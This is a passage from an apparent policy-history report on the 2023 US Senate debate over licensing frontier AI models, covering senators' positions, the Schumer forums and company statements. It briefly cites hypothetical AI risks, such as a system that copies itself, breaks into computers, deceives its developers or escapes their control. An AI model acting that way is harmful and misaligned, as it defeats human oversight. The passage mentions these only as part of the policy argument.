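| Coons, Ossoff, Padilla (D) | May: no position | Nothing later | None |
| Cruz (R) | June: against prior approval | October: against prior approval | None |

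Two of these fourteen senators moved towards licences, and a third, Klobuchar, went from taking no position to supporting a milder rule. None of the four who had backed a licence or an agency in May withdrew that support. The table treats silence as no change, so it could miss a senator who became less supportive without saying so. Durbin and Booker are the most likely to have done this, because each had said something encouraging in May and neither attended in July. Graham's July bill differs somewhat from his May proposal, since it would license companies like Facebook and Google for their size, whatever AI models they were building.

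Klobuchar introduced her bill with Thune two days before Altman's dismissal, but this is not good evidence that support for licensing was already fading, because she had not endorsed licences in May or July. She sat on a subcommittee whose chair supported licences, and heard Altman, Bengio and Russell argue for them, but she sponsored an alternative. Supporters of licences failed to win her over, which is consistent with licensing never having had many supporters in the Senate.

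A licensing bill needed 11 votes in the 21-member Judiciary Committee if everybody voted. By mid-September, only four members had explicitly asked for licences: Graham, Welch, Blumenthal and Hawley. Durbin and Booker wanted an agency, which makes six if that counts as support. The other fifteen had not all refused, and eight of the 21 had missed the May hearing. The committee was able to agree on some technology bills. Durbin said it had unanimously passed four on online child abuse the week before Altman testified. AI licensing never came to a vote, so the fifteen never had to record a position.

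### The opponents

Cruz was the Senate's most persistent critic of licensing. He spoke against prior approval in June, September and October, so his opposition began within weeks of Altman's testimony and was not a response to the November events at OpenAI. He was also the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, the other committee important to an AI law. If sponsors of a licensing bill wanted to give the Commerce Department any role, they would probably have needed Republican votes on that committee too.

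His objection is a serious one, because officials who must approve a model before its release have good reason to work slowly. People will blame them if they approve a model that does harm, but hardly anybody will know what was lost if they hold back a useful one for a year. Economists have made this complaint about the FDA for decades. Supporters of licensing can reply that a dangerous model may be impossible to recall once released. At the July hearing, Bengio made this argument about models that anybody can download. Whether the delay is justified depends on how dangerous the next models will be, which nobody could measure well in 2023. Amodei told the subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy", so an agency would have had to decide on applications without reliable tests.

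Marco Rubio, the Florida Republican who was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, worried that American rules would not bind foreign competitors. If an American company has to wait for a licence and a Chinese one does not, the licence may only change who builds the dangerous model. Several senators who wanted regulation shared this concern. Graham told Altman in May that no international body would get AI right without doing something about China. At the same hearing, Blumenthal rejected a pause in AI development because the rest of the world would not wait. Russell, who had visited the main Chinese institutions a month earlier, said in July that he thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat and that most Chinese systems were copies, not nearly as good as the American ones. That weakened Rubio's argument for 2023, but Russell also said that China's ambition to lead was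 real.

The House was a bigger obstacle than either senator. Speaker Kevin McCarthy opposed a new agency for AI, and the Speaker has more control over which bills reach the floor than the Senate majority leader. Even if a licensing law had won 60 votes in the Senate, it could not have passed the House unless McCarthy changed his mind or stepped aside. His objection would not have ruled out a milder law administered by the Commerce Department.

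The House removed McCarthy as Speaker on 3 October, before anybody could test his opposition to licensing. It did not elect Mike Johnson in his place until 25 October and could not pass any bill in the meantime. The vacancy is a weak explanation for a loss of momentum in the autumn, mainly because the House had no licensing bill close to a vote. If anything, McCarthy's removal helped licensing, because he opposed it. House committees also went on meeting, and an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and data on 18 October. The Senate was unaffected, and Schumer held his second Insight Forum on 24 October.

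### How the press judged momentum

In July, trade reporters covering Congress described licensing as "gaining steam", and in mid-September, after the framework came out, as "gaining momentum". The law firm Crowell & Moring said the July hearing had highlighted "bipartisan unanimity" in regulating AI technology.

These were impressions, and no reporter had counted votes. A framework, a hearing with Microsoft's president and a meeting of famous chief executives within one week would make almost any idea seem to be gaining support. The law firm's phrase is about regulating AI in general, which nearly every senator at the hearings favoured in some form. Of the senators present in July, only Blumenthal had explicitly asked for licences. Law firms also sell advice on new rules, so they have some interest in telling clients that rules are coming.

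The reporters were probably right about momentum, though, if it means that support was growing. Among the senators at the hearings, the number who explicitly wanted licences rose from two in May to three in July and four in September. But that was still only four of 100 senators, and there was very little sign that a law was getting close.

The press judgements also stop in mid-September, two months before the dismissal. In that time, Cruz repeated his objection, the House changed Speakers, and Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill. Blumenthal and Hawley left their framework in place but did not turn its licensing section into a bill.

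## What the Schumer forums showed

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing at which Altman proposed licences. More than 60 came to Schumer's first Insight Forum on 13 September, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on their framework. The forums are therefore better evidence of opinion in the wider Senate than the hearings. They also spanned the OpenAI crisis, with six before Altman's dismissal and three after it. But they were private, so the public record consists of Schumer's remarks, the guests' written statements and what people told reporters afterwards.

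### How the forums worked

At a hearing, senators take turns questioning a few witnesses in public, but Schumer wanted a conversation among people who disagreed. Afterwards he praised the guests because they "talked to each other unvarnished" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). At the first forum, the guests sat at a round table while the senators listened and could not ask questions. That forum lasted six hours, the second lasted three, and some later ones lasted only two.

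Schumer and his three co-hosts chose the guests. He told Axios that he had called each of the 22 people on the first list himself and had promised AI's critics ample time to ask questions. The four hosts, who made up the Senate AI Working Group, reported in their May 2024 roadmap that more than 150 experts took part in the forums overall.

According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), the organisers of the eighth forum asked guests for written statements of up to five pages beforehand. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes statements from 15 of the 17 guests. These are the most reliable evidence of what guests wanted, though they cannot show how senators reacted.

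Schumer told Axios that committees would write the AI bills with technical information from the forums, and that his model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip-making. The forums could still show him which ideas had enough support to include in a package.

### The first forum

Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the guests on 13 September were public figures from well-known technology companies. They included Altman, Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. IBM and Nvidia also sent representatives. The other guests included Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, Meredith Stiehm, president of a screenwriters' union, and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the organisation Humane Intelligence.

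Schumer asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. He presented this as the day's main result, but the question was too broad to reveal much. OpenAI and IBM could both answer yes, even though OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a licensing agency and IBM had told the Senate in May that Congress should not regulate the technology itself.

The best source on licensing is Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*. Schumer told reporters that "some people mentioned licensing and testing and other ways of regulation", but "no consensus emerged yet". Roll Call connected the remark to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, then less than a week old. His office's transcript of his remarks outside the room does not include this one, so he was probably answering a question.

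The guests also disagreed about who should regulate. Some asked Congress for a new AI agency, according to Miller, while others preferred existing bodies such as the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, lists the choice of regulator among the topics Schumer mentioned, alongside open-source models, health care, elections and jobs. Even the guests who asked for a new agency did not necessarily agree with Altman.

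Axios reported that the afternoon session would let senators, officials and groups "dig deeper into regulatory questions, such as licensing". But when Schumer briefed reporters a second time that day, he said the discussion had turned to AI in health care and workers who might lose their jobs. He also talked about the 2024 election and watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated material. He didn't report any progress on licensing, though the guests may have discussed it.

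Schumer's "no consensus" remark is better evidence that agreement was missing from the start than that support for licensing had declined. He was describing 22 guests at their first meeting, who had no earlier agreement that could have broken down. "No consensus" is sometimes a polite way of saying that an idea is losing, but the word "yet" suggests that he thought agreement was still possible, and trade reporters were describing licensing as gaining momentum that same week.

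### Four critics, three of them open to licences

Some of the loudest complaints about the first forum came from senators who wanted stricter AI regulation. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended and told Axios that senators were "sitting there" and asking no questions. She called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent. Graham stayed away. Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* reported that he compared the event to legislators meeting beer distributors to solve problems caused by alcohol, and that he did not want advice on AI from social media companies that Congress had yet to get "under control".

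Hawley also did not attend, but he told reporters outside the room that he wanted laws that were not "dictated by tech moguls". When Communications Daily asked him about licensing, he said it could be "sensible" if it gave the public a view into a company's operations. This was a cautious endorsement, though he had put licensing first in his own framework the week before.

Warren and Graham had introduced a bill in July to license the largest online platforms, so three of the four critics were open to some form of licensing. Their complaints were about who attended the forum and who could speak, and are not evidence of opposition to licensing.

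Rubio is a partial exception. He also stayed away, and said the heads of big companies favour regulation "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators". This was a complaint about the guests, but it is also the standard argument that licences protect large firms from small ones. He objected to licensing itself too, because of foreign competition.

The boycott probably did some harm to the case for licensing. Graham and Hawley, two of the few senators who had asked for licences, missed that year's largest gathering of senators on AI and so lost a chance to win over colleagues from other committees.

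### The other forums before the dismissal

The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Henshall (2023) reported in TIME that Schumer again asked for a show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding, and again every hand went up. Senator Rounds afterwards suggested $8 billion for the next year, rising to $32 billion by the third year. The senators were looking for points of agreement, and research funding was easier to agree on than a regulator that could refuse to license a company.

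At least one guest, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, led an organisation that supported licences. His Future of Life Institute had organised the March petition for a pause in AI development. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), by Encode Justice and the institute, backed "a tiered federal licensing regime" similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. It argued that Congress did not have to choose between addressing present harms and future catastrophes.

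Tegmark told Henshall that when he tried to talk about a "reckless race toward superintelligence", another guest shut him down, which reminded him of climate denial. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published a manifesto against AI regulation, also attended. So warnings of catastrophe were already meeting resistance more than three weeks before Altman's dismissal. But a forum on innovation with several investors present was an unfriendly place to raise the subject, and one guest's reaction doesn't show what senators thought.

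Henshall also discussed the proposal to license models like GPT-4 alongside a "light touch" bill for self-certification, and called broad regulation of this kind perhaps the most contested category. Klon Kitchen, an analyst at a Washington consulting firm, told him that the Senate leadership could choose between such bills when it put together a package. Kitchen expected the presidential election to make ambitious laws harder to pass in 2024 and thought Congress would end up with "incremental, narrow fixes". There were thus already reasons in October, before the OpenAI crisis, to expect a licensing law to struggle.

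The next four forums took place on 1 and 8 November and dealt with narrower subjects. At the third, on jobs, the head of a nurses' union wanted employers to have to show that AI tools were safe and fair. At the fourth, on high-risk uses such as lending and health care, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested minimum performance requirements for AI that makes important decisions about people. At the fifth, on elections, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted companies to test AI tools before and after deployment, much as builders assess a project's effect on the environment. All three proposals would have tightened the rules on AI, and some included the idea that a company should prove its product works, but none required a federal permit for a model.

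The sixth forum, on privacy and liability, came closest to discussing a new agency. Chris Lewis, president of the consumer group Public Knowledge, wanted an expert regulator for digital platforms that could keep up with innovation and deal with complicated questions about who should pay when a platform's product does harm. He thought existing law could handle many AI cases. At the same forum, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation defended open-source models, which anybody can download and change. His foundation had just published a statement, with more than 1,700 signatures, that called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to rely on tight proprietary control of AI. Licensing is hard to combine with open-source development because a developer cannot withdraw a freely copied model if the government revokes its licence.

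Miller reports no requests for licences at the second to sixth forums. Her tracker relies partly on what participants chose to tell her, so she may have missed a request made in a written statement or in a remark that nobody repeated. But a proposal with wide support would probably have come up often enough for somebody to mention it.

### The December session on risk

The seventh forum, on transparency and copyright, met on 29 November, twelve days after the dismissal. Most of the discussion was about artists, news publishers and the data that companies use to train models. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer called for "more robust disclosure requirements", building on President Biden's executive order. The ninth forum, on national security, met on 6 December and was dominated by arms makers and technology companies. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) reports agreement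 on American leadership and more investment in defence AI. Neither subject gave guests much reason to bring up licensing.

The eighth forum, held on the same day as the ninth, was about "doomsday scenarios", the subject most relevant to the case for licences. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed against long-term harm. He then asked the 17 guests to give their probabilities of doom and of hope in 30 seconds or less. The first hour was about risks and the second about solutions.

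Three guests asked in writing for licences or an equivalent. Bourgon's institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, expected such AI to cause human extinction if anybody built it with current methods. He called for a new federal office with "the power to license cutting edge or frontier AI development". Until then, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop a project in a national security emergency.

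Yoshua Bengio's proposal meets the strict definition of licensing, though he never used the word licence. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he wrote that a developer should get authorisation only after showing with scientific evidence that a powerful system would be safe enough. He wanted developers to show this before both full training and release, and the government to be able to stop either. He praised the executive order for requiring companies to report large training projects, but noted that it imposed no controls. Stuart Russell made a similar proposal in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), placing "the onus" on developers to prove safety to regulators before release, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do. He suggested starting with a few clear failures, such as a system that copies itself or breaks into other computers.

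Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, explicitly opposed licensing in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He argued that some large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to obtain rules, including licences, that "pull up the ladder" behind them. He wanted Congress to regulate AI's applications, not the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a weapon, he wrote, and the government regulates the weapon without licensing powerful motors.

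Ng and Bengio disagreed most directly about whether a model's size indicates how dangerous it is. Bengio proposed using the computing power used in training as a rough sign of danger, because regulators cannot know what an advanced system will be able to do before somebody builds it. Ng compared this to judging a motor's danger by its horsepower, since a small model can also give bad medical advice or spread false information. His argument works well for harms that depend on how people use a model, but it is weaker for the harms that worried Bengio and Russell, such as a system escaping its developer's control before anybody has built a product with it.

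The dispute over licences therefore depended heavily on how likely that second kind of harm was. Ng roughly estimated the risk over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue and tries to wipe out humanity at below 0.1 per cent, and the chances that other AI systems fail to stop it and that it gains the means at below 1 per cent each. These limits multiply to one in ten million. He presented the figures as an illustration and admitted his assumptions were debatable. The main weakness is that the three steps may be connected, since a system clever enough to deceive its developers might also be good at avoiding detection and getting hold of weapons. Bengio thought the studies he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

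Other guests were sceptical of the whole subject. Casado (2023), a partner at the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, warned in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that alarm about the end of humanity could lead to misguided rules. Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to deal with the harm AI was already doing (Data & Society, 2023). She wanted Congress to mandate enforceable protections for civil rights and personal data.

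OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, the head of a team that studied catastrophic risks. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) describes the company's own tests and safety thresholds but does not mention licensing or a new agency, both of which OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for seven months earlier. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its position, because Mądry ran a research team and wrote about its work, and a company does not repeat its whole policy in every statement. Still, it is one of the few things at the forums that might support the crisis account.

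### Comparing the forums before and after

The table gives the reported calls for licences or a new agency at each forum. Guest numbers come from Miller.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Topic | Guests | Licences or a new agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | General | 22 | Some guests raise licensing; others prefer existing bodies |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | None reported |
| 3 | 1 November | Jobs | 15 | None reported |
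| 4 | 1 November | High-risk uses | 16 | None reported |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections | 18 | None reported |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | One guest wants a regulator for digital platforms |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | None reported |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk and "doomsday" | 17 | Three guests want licences or the equivalent; one opposes them by name |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | None reported |

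The clearest requests for licences came after the crisis, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the crisis had reduced support. That does not mean that support had grown. In June, Schumer had already put "doomsday scenarios" on his list of topics, and a session on that subject was bound to include people who wanted strict controls. If he had held it in October, the same three guests would probably have asked for the same things. Comparing forums with different topics and guests can only detect a very large change in opinion.

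Attendance by senators is not a much better measure. It fell from more than 60 at the first forum to 11, besides the hosts, on 8 November, when two forums met. It was five on 29 November and seven on 6 December. Most of the fall therefore came before Altman's dismissal. Musk and Zuckerberg also helped draw senators to the first forum.

The fairest comparison is between statements by the same person over time. Bengio and Russell had asked the Judiciary subcommittee for licences in July, and their December proposals were no weaker. Schumer also sounded much the same. In September he argued that government had to set guardrails because rogue companies would drag the others down. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) for the eighth forum, he said Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" against "a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies", including for long-term risks. In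 September he expected legislation to take longer than weeks but less than years, and on 29 November he still said "months, not days, not years".

The OpenAI affair hardly appears in the record of the risk session. Bengio, Bourgon, Russell, Ng and Mądry did not mention Altman's dismissal 19 days earlier in their statements, and neither did Schumer in his opening or closing remarks. Ng could easily have raised it, since he was arguing that people exaggerate AI's dangers. Guests also discussed whether the alarm over AI was a ploy to shut out competitors, and those who spoke to Miller said the room quickly rejected the idea.

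One piece of evidence points the other way. Schumer told reporters that the guests had taken a calmer approach to doomsday risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. This might have made strict rules seem less urgent to him, but with Ng and Casado on the guest list, a calmer discussion was likely whatever had happened at OpenAI.

The OpenAI board crisis was unlikely to change the minds of guests like Bengio and Ng, who had held their views for some time. It would have had more effect on undecided senators such as Hirono, who in May could not yet picture a licensing scheme. Because the forums were closed, those senators had no occasion there to say publicly whether they had changed their minds.

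## What AI companies said about licensing before the crisis

The day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Sam Altman told an audience of business leaders that AI did not yet need heavy regulation. The crisis account depends on OpenAI still asking for licences at that point. If Altman had changed his mind, licensing had already lost its most famous supporter, and the earlier-decline account would have the kind of evidence it otherwise lacks. But he may only ever have wanted licences for models far more powerful than OpenAI's.

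### What OpenAI asked for in May

Altman's written and spoken testimony at the May hearing differed. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. Congress could therefore have met that request without creating a licensing regime. At the hearing he left out registration and proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript). He told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests for dangerous abilities before release, and that independent experts, not only the company and the agency, should check the results.

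Altman was less clear about which models the licensing scheme would cover. He told Hirono that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. He told Ossoff that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working on weaker models should be able to continue under different rules. But Graham had earlier asked him whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence. Altman had replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this," and begun another sentence before Graham cut him off. A senator who heard only that exchange could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to require a licence.

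Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's co-founders put the exemption in writing. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies. Above the threshold, it went well beyond national licensing, proposing an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, with power to examine systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a model (quoted in AI Impacts, 2023).

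The blog Jabberwocking objected that OpenAI's written proposal in May exempted all of the company's existing, profitable products and amounted to "no effective regulation at all", though the writer also doubted that anybody could regulate AI effectively. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. By September, the senators were asking for more than OpenAI had asked for in writing in May.

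### Taipei and San Francisco

On 25 September Altman told an audience in Taipei that OpenAI had called for regulation "but only of the most powerful systems". *OpenAI CEO says possible to get regulation wrong* (Blanchard, Reuters) quotes his examples of models that "probably deserve some regulation", which were those "like 10,000 times the power of GPT4" or as smart as human civilisation. He also said that he worried about too little regulation, and that he was glad not to have to judge an aircraft's safety every time he boarded one.

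Seven weeks later Altman spoke about AI at the APEC summit for chief executives in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Altman Says 'Heavy Regulation' on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023) put the panel on a Wednesday, which would be 15 November, while Mollman's *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (2023) put it on Thursday the 16th, the day before OpenAI dismissed him.

The panel almost certainly took place on Thursday, 16 November. Associated Press photo captions in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) and *Corporate, Global Leaders Peer into a Future* (AP, 2023) give that date, and the second caption names all four people on stage. NTD's listing, *Open AI CEO and Other High Tech Leaders Discuss AI* (2023), announced the panel for 6:30 p.m. Eastern time on the 16th, less than an hour before it was due to begin. The advance programme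 described by CalChamber (2023), California's chamber of commerce, also placed the AI session on the summit's second full day. Bloomberg's story is dated 16 November, so "Wednesday" was probably a slip. The panel preceded the dismissal on either date.

O'Sullivan, in the New Zealand Herald, gives the fullest account of Altman's remarks. Altman thought AI did not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". He thought people might want "collective global supervision" once a model could do the work of a whole company, then a country, then the world. He said the industry was concerned with getting sensible guardrails on "the real frontier models" without regulatory capture or stopping open-source work. He admitted that OpenAI had a difficult message, since it was in effect asking people to trust that AI would become "really powerful and really scary" and that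 governments would have to regulate it later. He had made much the same complaint on the *Hard Fork* podcast.

### A retreat or the same threshold?

The table sets out what OpenAI said on each date about the models it had in mind and the control it wanted.

| Date in 2023 | Which models | What kind of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May, in writing | Those above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | Licensing or registration | Altman |
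| 16 May, in person | Much stronger ones than those of 2023 | A licence that an agency can take away | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 22 May | Those above "a significant capability threshold" | Licences, audits and international inspection | OpenAI |
| 25 September | Those "like 10,000 times the power of GPT4" | "Some regulation" | Blanchard |
| 16 November | Those that can match the output of a whole company or more | "Collective global supervision" | O'Sullivan |

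Altman had exempted existing models from licensing since May, so his APEC remark was less of a reversal than Bloomberg's headline might suggest. It was also consistent with his September remark in Taipei. He did not say there what he meant by power, but a common rule of thumb in the industry is that each full GPT generation uses about 100 times as much computing power as the last. If he meant computing power, two generations would take about 10,000 times as much. He told the APEC audience that heavy regulation might become necessary at about that point. He was probably speaking loosely both times, but nothing in the two remarks suggests he changed his mind between them.

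At the May hearing, Altman's examples of a threshold were the ability to manipulate people and the ability to help create a new biological agent. He also told Hawley that AI's ability to persuade people was one of his greatest concerns, because models were improving and an election was a year away. A threshold based on persuasion might have covered a model released soon after GPT-4, whereas one based on doing the work of a whole country would not have covered any model for years.

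Altman stopped mentioning licences, at least in the remarks that reporters quoted. In May, he told Senator Kennedy that he would first create a licensing agency. In the autumn, he spoke of "some regulation" and "supervision", although a conference audience is less likely than a Senate committee to ask for details.

Altman kept the exemption he had set out in May for models below a threshold, but he described the threshold as further off and said less about what would happen when a model crossed it. This modest softening began at least seven weeks before his dismissal. He openly broke with the licensing proposal at a May 2025 hearing that Fortune (2025) described as all about winning the AI race, though OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

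### Microsoft's support

Microsoft was more consistent. Axios reported in July that the company had released a blueprint for AI regulation soon after Altman's testimony, proposing a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The blueprint targeted the small number of models that were very advanced or "redefining the frontier", not the existing range of AI models. Like OpenAI, Microsoft preferred to base licensing on a model's capabilities or its specific safety and security risks.

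Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing just as firmly at the subcommittee's hearing on 12 September. Quartz (2023) quoted him calling licences "indispensable" in high-risk situations, although he accepted that they would not solve every problem. He compared them to driving licences and said a company should need one before offering "the model or the application". Because it included applications, his version was broader than the threshold in OpenAI's post, which concerned only model capability.

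Microsoft's support for licensing was not independent of OpenAI's. Altman's written testimony described a multibillion-dollar Microsoft investment in January 2023, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2021, and said that the two companies shared a commitment to safe AI. Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, but it would profit from OpenAI's success and so had reason to want rules acceptable to OpenAI.

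Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights told Axios he feared that companies which welcomed regulation would find something wrong with every actual bill, as they had with bills on social media. At the May hearing, Blumenthal had said other industries did the same, though he thought Altman and IBM were sincere. No licensing bill for frontier models came up for a vote in 2023, so neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had to accept or reject specific terms.

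### The companies that wanted something else

IBM had opposed licensing since OpenAI proposed it, but its witness in May, Christina Montgomery, opposed licences less firmly than she opposed a new agency. When Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she said "some of them, potentially, yes", which is the closest IBM came to supporting licences. She then tried to return to the question of which uses were risky. She later told Coons that Congress should not slow down action on existing risks, since regulators already had powers in their own fields.

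By July IBM had hardened its language. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it urged the government to make "every agency" an AI agency and warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios. The obstacle would be that a single product can involve several businesses. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to a hospital. A licensing law would have to settle which of them must apply and whether a change by the second company requires a new application. IBM also argued that a licence could not keep up with what people were still learning about the risks.

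Google took a similar position in July, preferring to use existing agencies' expertise rather than create a new agency. Anthropic asked for compulsory safety tests, which also fell short of licensing because a body with no power to issue licences could have run them.

Stability AI, which released models anybody could download, had sent a letter for the record of the May hearing. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, told Axios that the company was "hesitant" about a licence that let a handful of firms continue advanced research while shutting out most other developers. He wanted the government to start by funding NIST, the federal standards institute, so that it could learn to measure risk.

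Meta had taken no position on licensing by July, although licensing could have affected it more than most companies. It was preparing to expand its LLaMA model from research into commercial use, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine" for open models under a licensing regime. Amazon, which had a partnership with Stability AI, had not made its view clear either. When Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, appeared beside Altman at APEC, he said Meta had consulted White House officials and other elected leaders while developing Llama 2. Bloomberg quoted him calling such steps necessary, but licensing would have gone much further by requiring the government's permission.

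### Regulatory capture

The most common objection to OpenAI's proposal was that it would help OpenAI. Critics used the term regulatory capture for two different arguments.

The first argument is about cost. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, pointed out in response to Altman's testimony that firms often support regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. If applying for a licence costs $5 million, the costs of a company that spends $500 million on a model would rise by 1 per cent, while those of a start-up that spends $5 million would double. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* added that a start-up would have no incentive to grow past the size at which licensing began. On this argument, licences protect big companies even if the licensing agency is honest and competent.

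The second argument is closer to what Hawley meant when he said that industries capture their agencies. Hardcore Software, a newsletter, argued that a well-placed company asking for regulation is attempting capture, because it knows more about the technology than the regulators do. The agency would need advice on what to test and whom to hire, and the leading developers would be the obvious people to ask. Altman's testimony gave this worry some support. He told Hawley that he wanted to build on the safety standards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4, and he offered to recommend people to Kennedy who could administer the rules. Even Marcus, who wanted an agency, told Welch that the agency might look busy while only the big companies could afford to comply.

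Supporters of licensing answered mainly that small companies would not need a licence. Altman told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Hawley told Axios in July that he did not want a "hugely onerous regime" that only major companies could manage, so he was already open to licences before the framework appeared. He was thinking mostly of disclosure, with some guardrails companies would have to meet. Blumenthal said companies with fewer resources could comply but did not explain how.

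An exemption protects a company that stays small, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI must cross the threshold at some point. Hawley's lighter licence would make crossing it cheaper. But the more that licence relied on disclosure, the more it would resemble registration, and the less useful it would be against a dangerous model.

Regulatory capture does not easily explain either Google's position or Altman's high threshold. Google had the money, lawyers and models to do well under a licensing regime, yet it preferred to rely on existing agencies. If only a model 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4 had needed a licence, the rule would not have burdened start-ups in 2023 or protected OpenAI from competitors. It also would not have protected the public from the models then on sale. OpenAI might still have gained later, because it could have helped to write the rules its rivals would face.

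Americans for Prosperity had another objection, which applies even if no company captures the agency. It warned that a government able to refuse licences could use them to control speech, and asked whether officials would license a chatbot from a conservative search engine. Montgomery's preferred approach would limit this danger because it regulates particular uses. Supporters could also have written a law that tied refusals to specific safety tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but the Blumenthal–Hawley framework was not that detailed.

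### Open models

A company that runs its model on its own computers, as OpenAI does, can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In his written testimony, Altman gave this as a reason for keeping the underlying files within OpenAI and Microsoft. The developer of an open model gives up that control by publishing the files, and a licence would probably require someone to have it. Brooks said Stability AI could be transparent about a model's performance and limits but couldn't know how the wider community would use it. If a licence made the developer responsible for every later use, companies might stop publishing models.

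OpenAI and Microsoft both replied that their licensing proposals would exempt most open models. At APEC, Altman called open source "awesome" and said he hoped to see more of it. The exemption reassured developers only while open models stayed well behind the most advanced ones. Quartz noted in September that it was still unclear which models OpenAI's exemption covered.

Supporters could not promise that licensing would leave open development alone for models above the threshold. Their best reply was the one Bengio had given senators in July, that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it. The critics were right that licensing would burden open developers most at the frontier, but supporters thought an irreversible mistake would also do the most harm there. Which concern should matter more depends on how dangerous such a model would be. Stability AI's wish to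 fund better measurement of that danger first was reasonable, even though the company stood to benefit from the delay.

### Measuring models by computing power

For any of these exemptions to work, developers must be able to tell in advance whether it applies. They could not do so with a capability threshold because nobody yet had reliable tests, so Microsoft proposed a threshold based on computing power until researchers developed something better.

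Experts who spoke to Axios called this a faulty measure, for much the same reason Ng later gave at the December forum. Brooks listed other factors that matter, including training data quality, how prone the model is to bias, and whether it can use the internet or publish content.

The computing threshold would also become out of date. Altman told Ossoff that it might have to move up or down, moving down as researchers found more efficient methods. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to get the same ability, then after three years a model trained just below the threshold would be as capable as one that needed eight times the limit when Congress set it. A law with a fixed number would gradually exempt increasingly dangerous models. In his written testimony, Altman asked for rules flexible enough to adapt, which would mean letting an agency move the threshold. That would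 give the agency more discretion and the industry more reason to lobby it.

The objections are strongest if an agency uses computing power to decide whether a model is dangerous. They are weaker if the agency uses it only to choose which models to examine. A harmless large model would then get its licence after a delay and some expense. But the agency would still miss dangerous small models, and it would still need the capability tests that Microsoft was waiting for, because without them officials would have no sound basis for refusing a licence.

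### Whether any company changed sides

IBM's language changed most between May and July, from a grudging "potentially" to "an enormous obstacle". But Montgomery had already rejected a new agency in May, and she told Durbin that IBM had been calling for its use-by-use approach for years. IBM did not abandon an earlier position, so its submission is not evidence that support for licensing was falling.

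OpenAI moved a little away from its May testimony, towards a more distant threshold and vaguer controls, but Altman was still asking for rules on the most powerful models the day before his dismissal. Microsoft was asking for licences as late as September. No company is on public record as having supported licensing in May and opposed it by 17 November.

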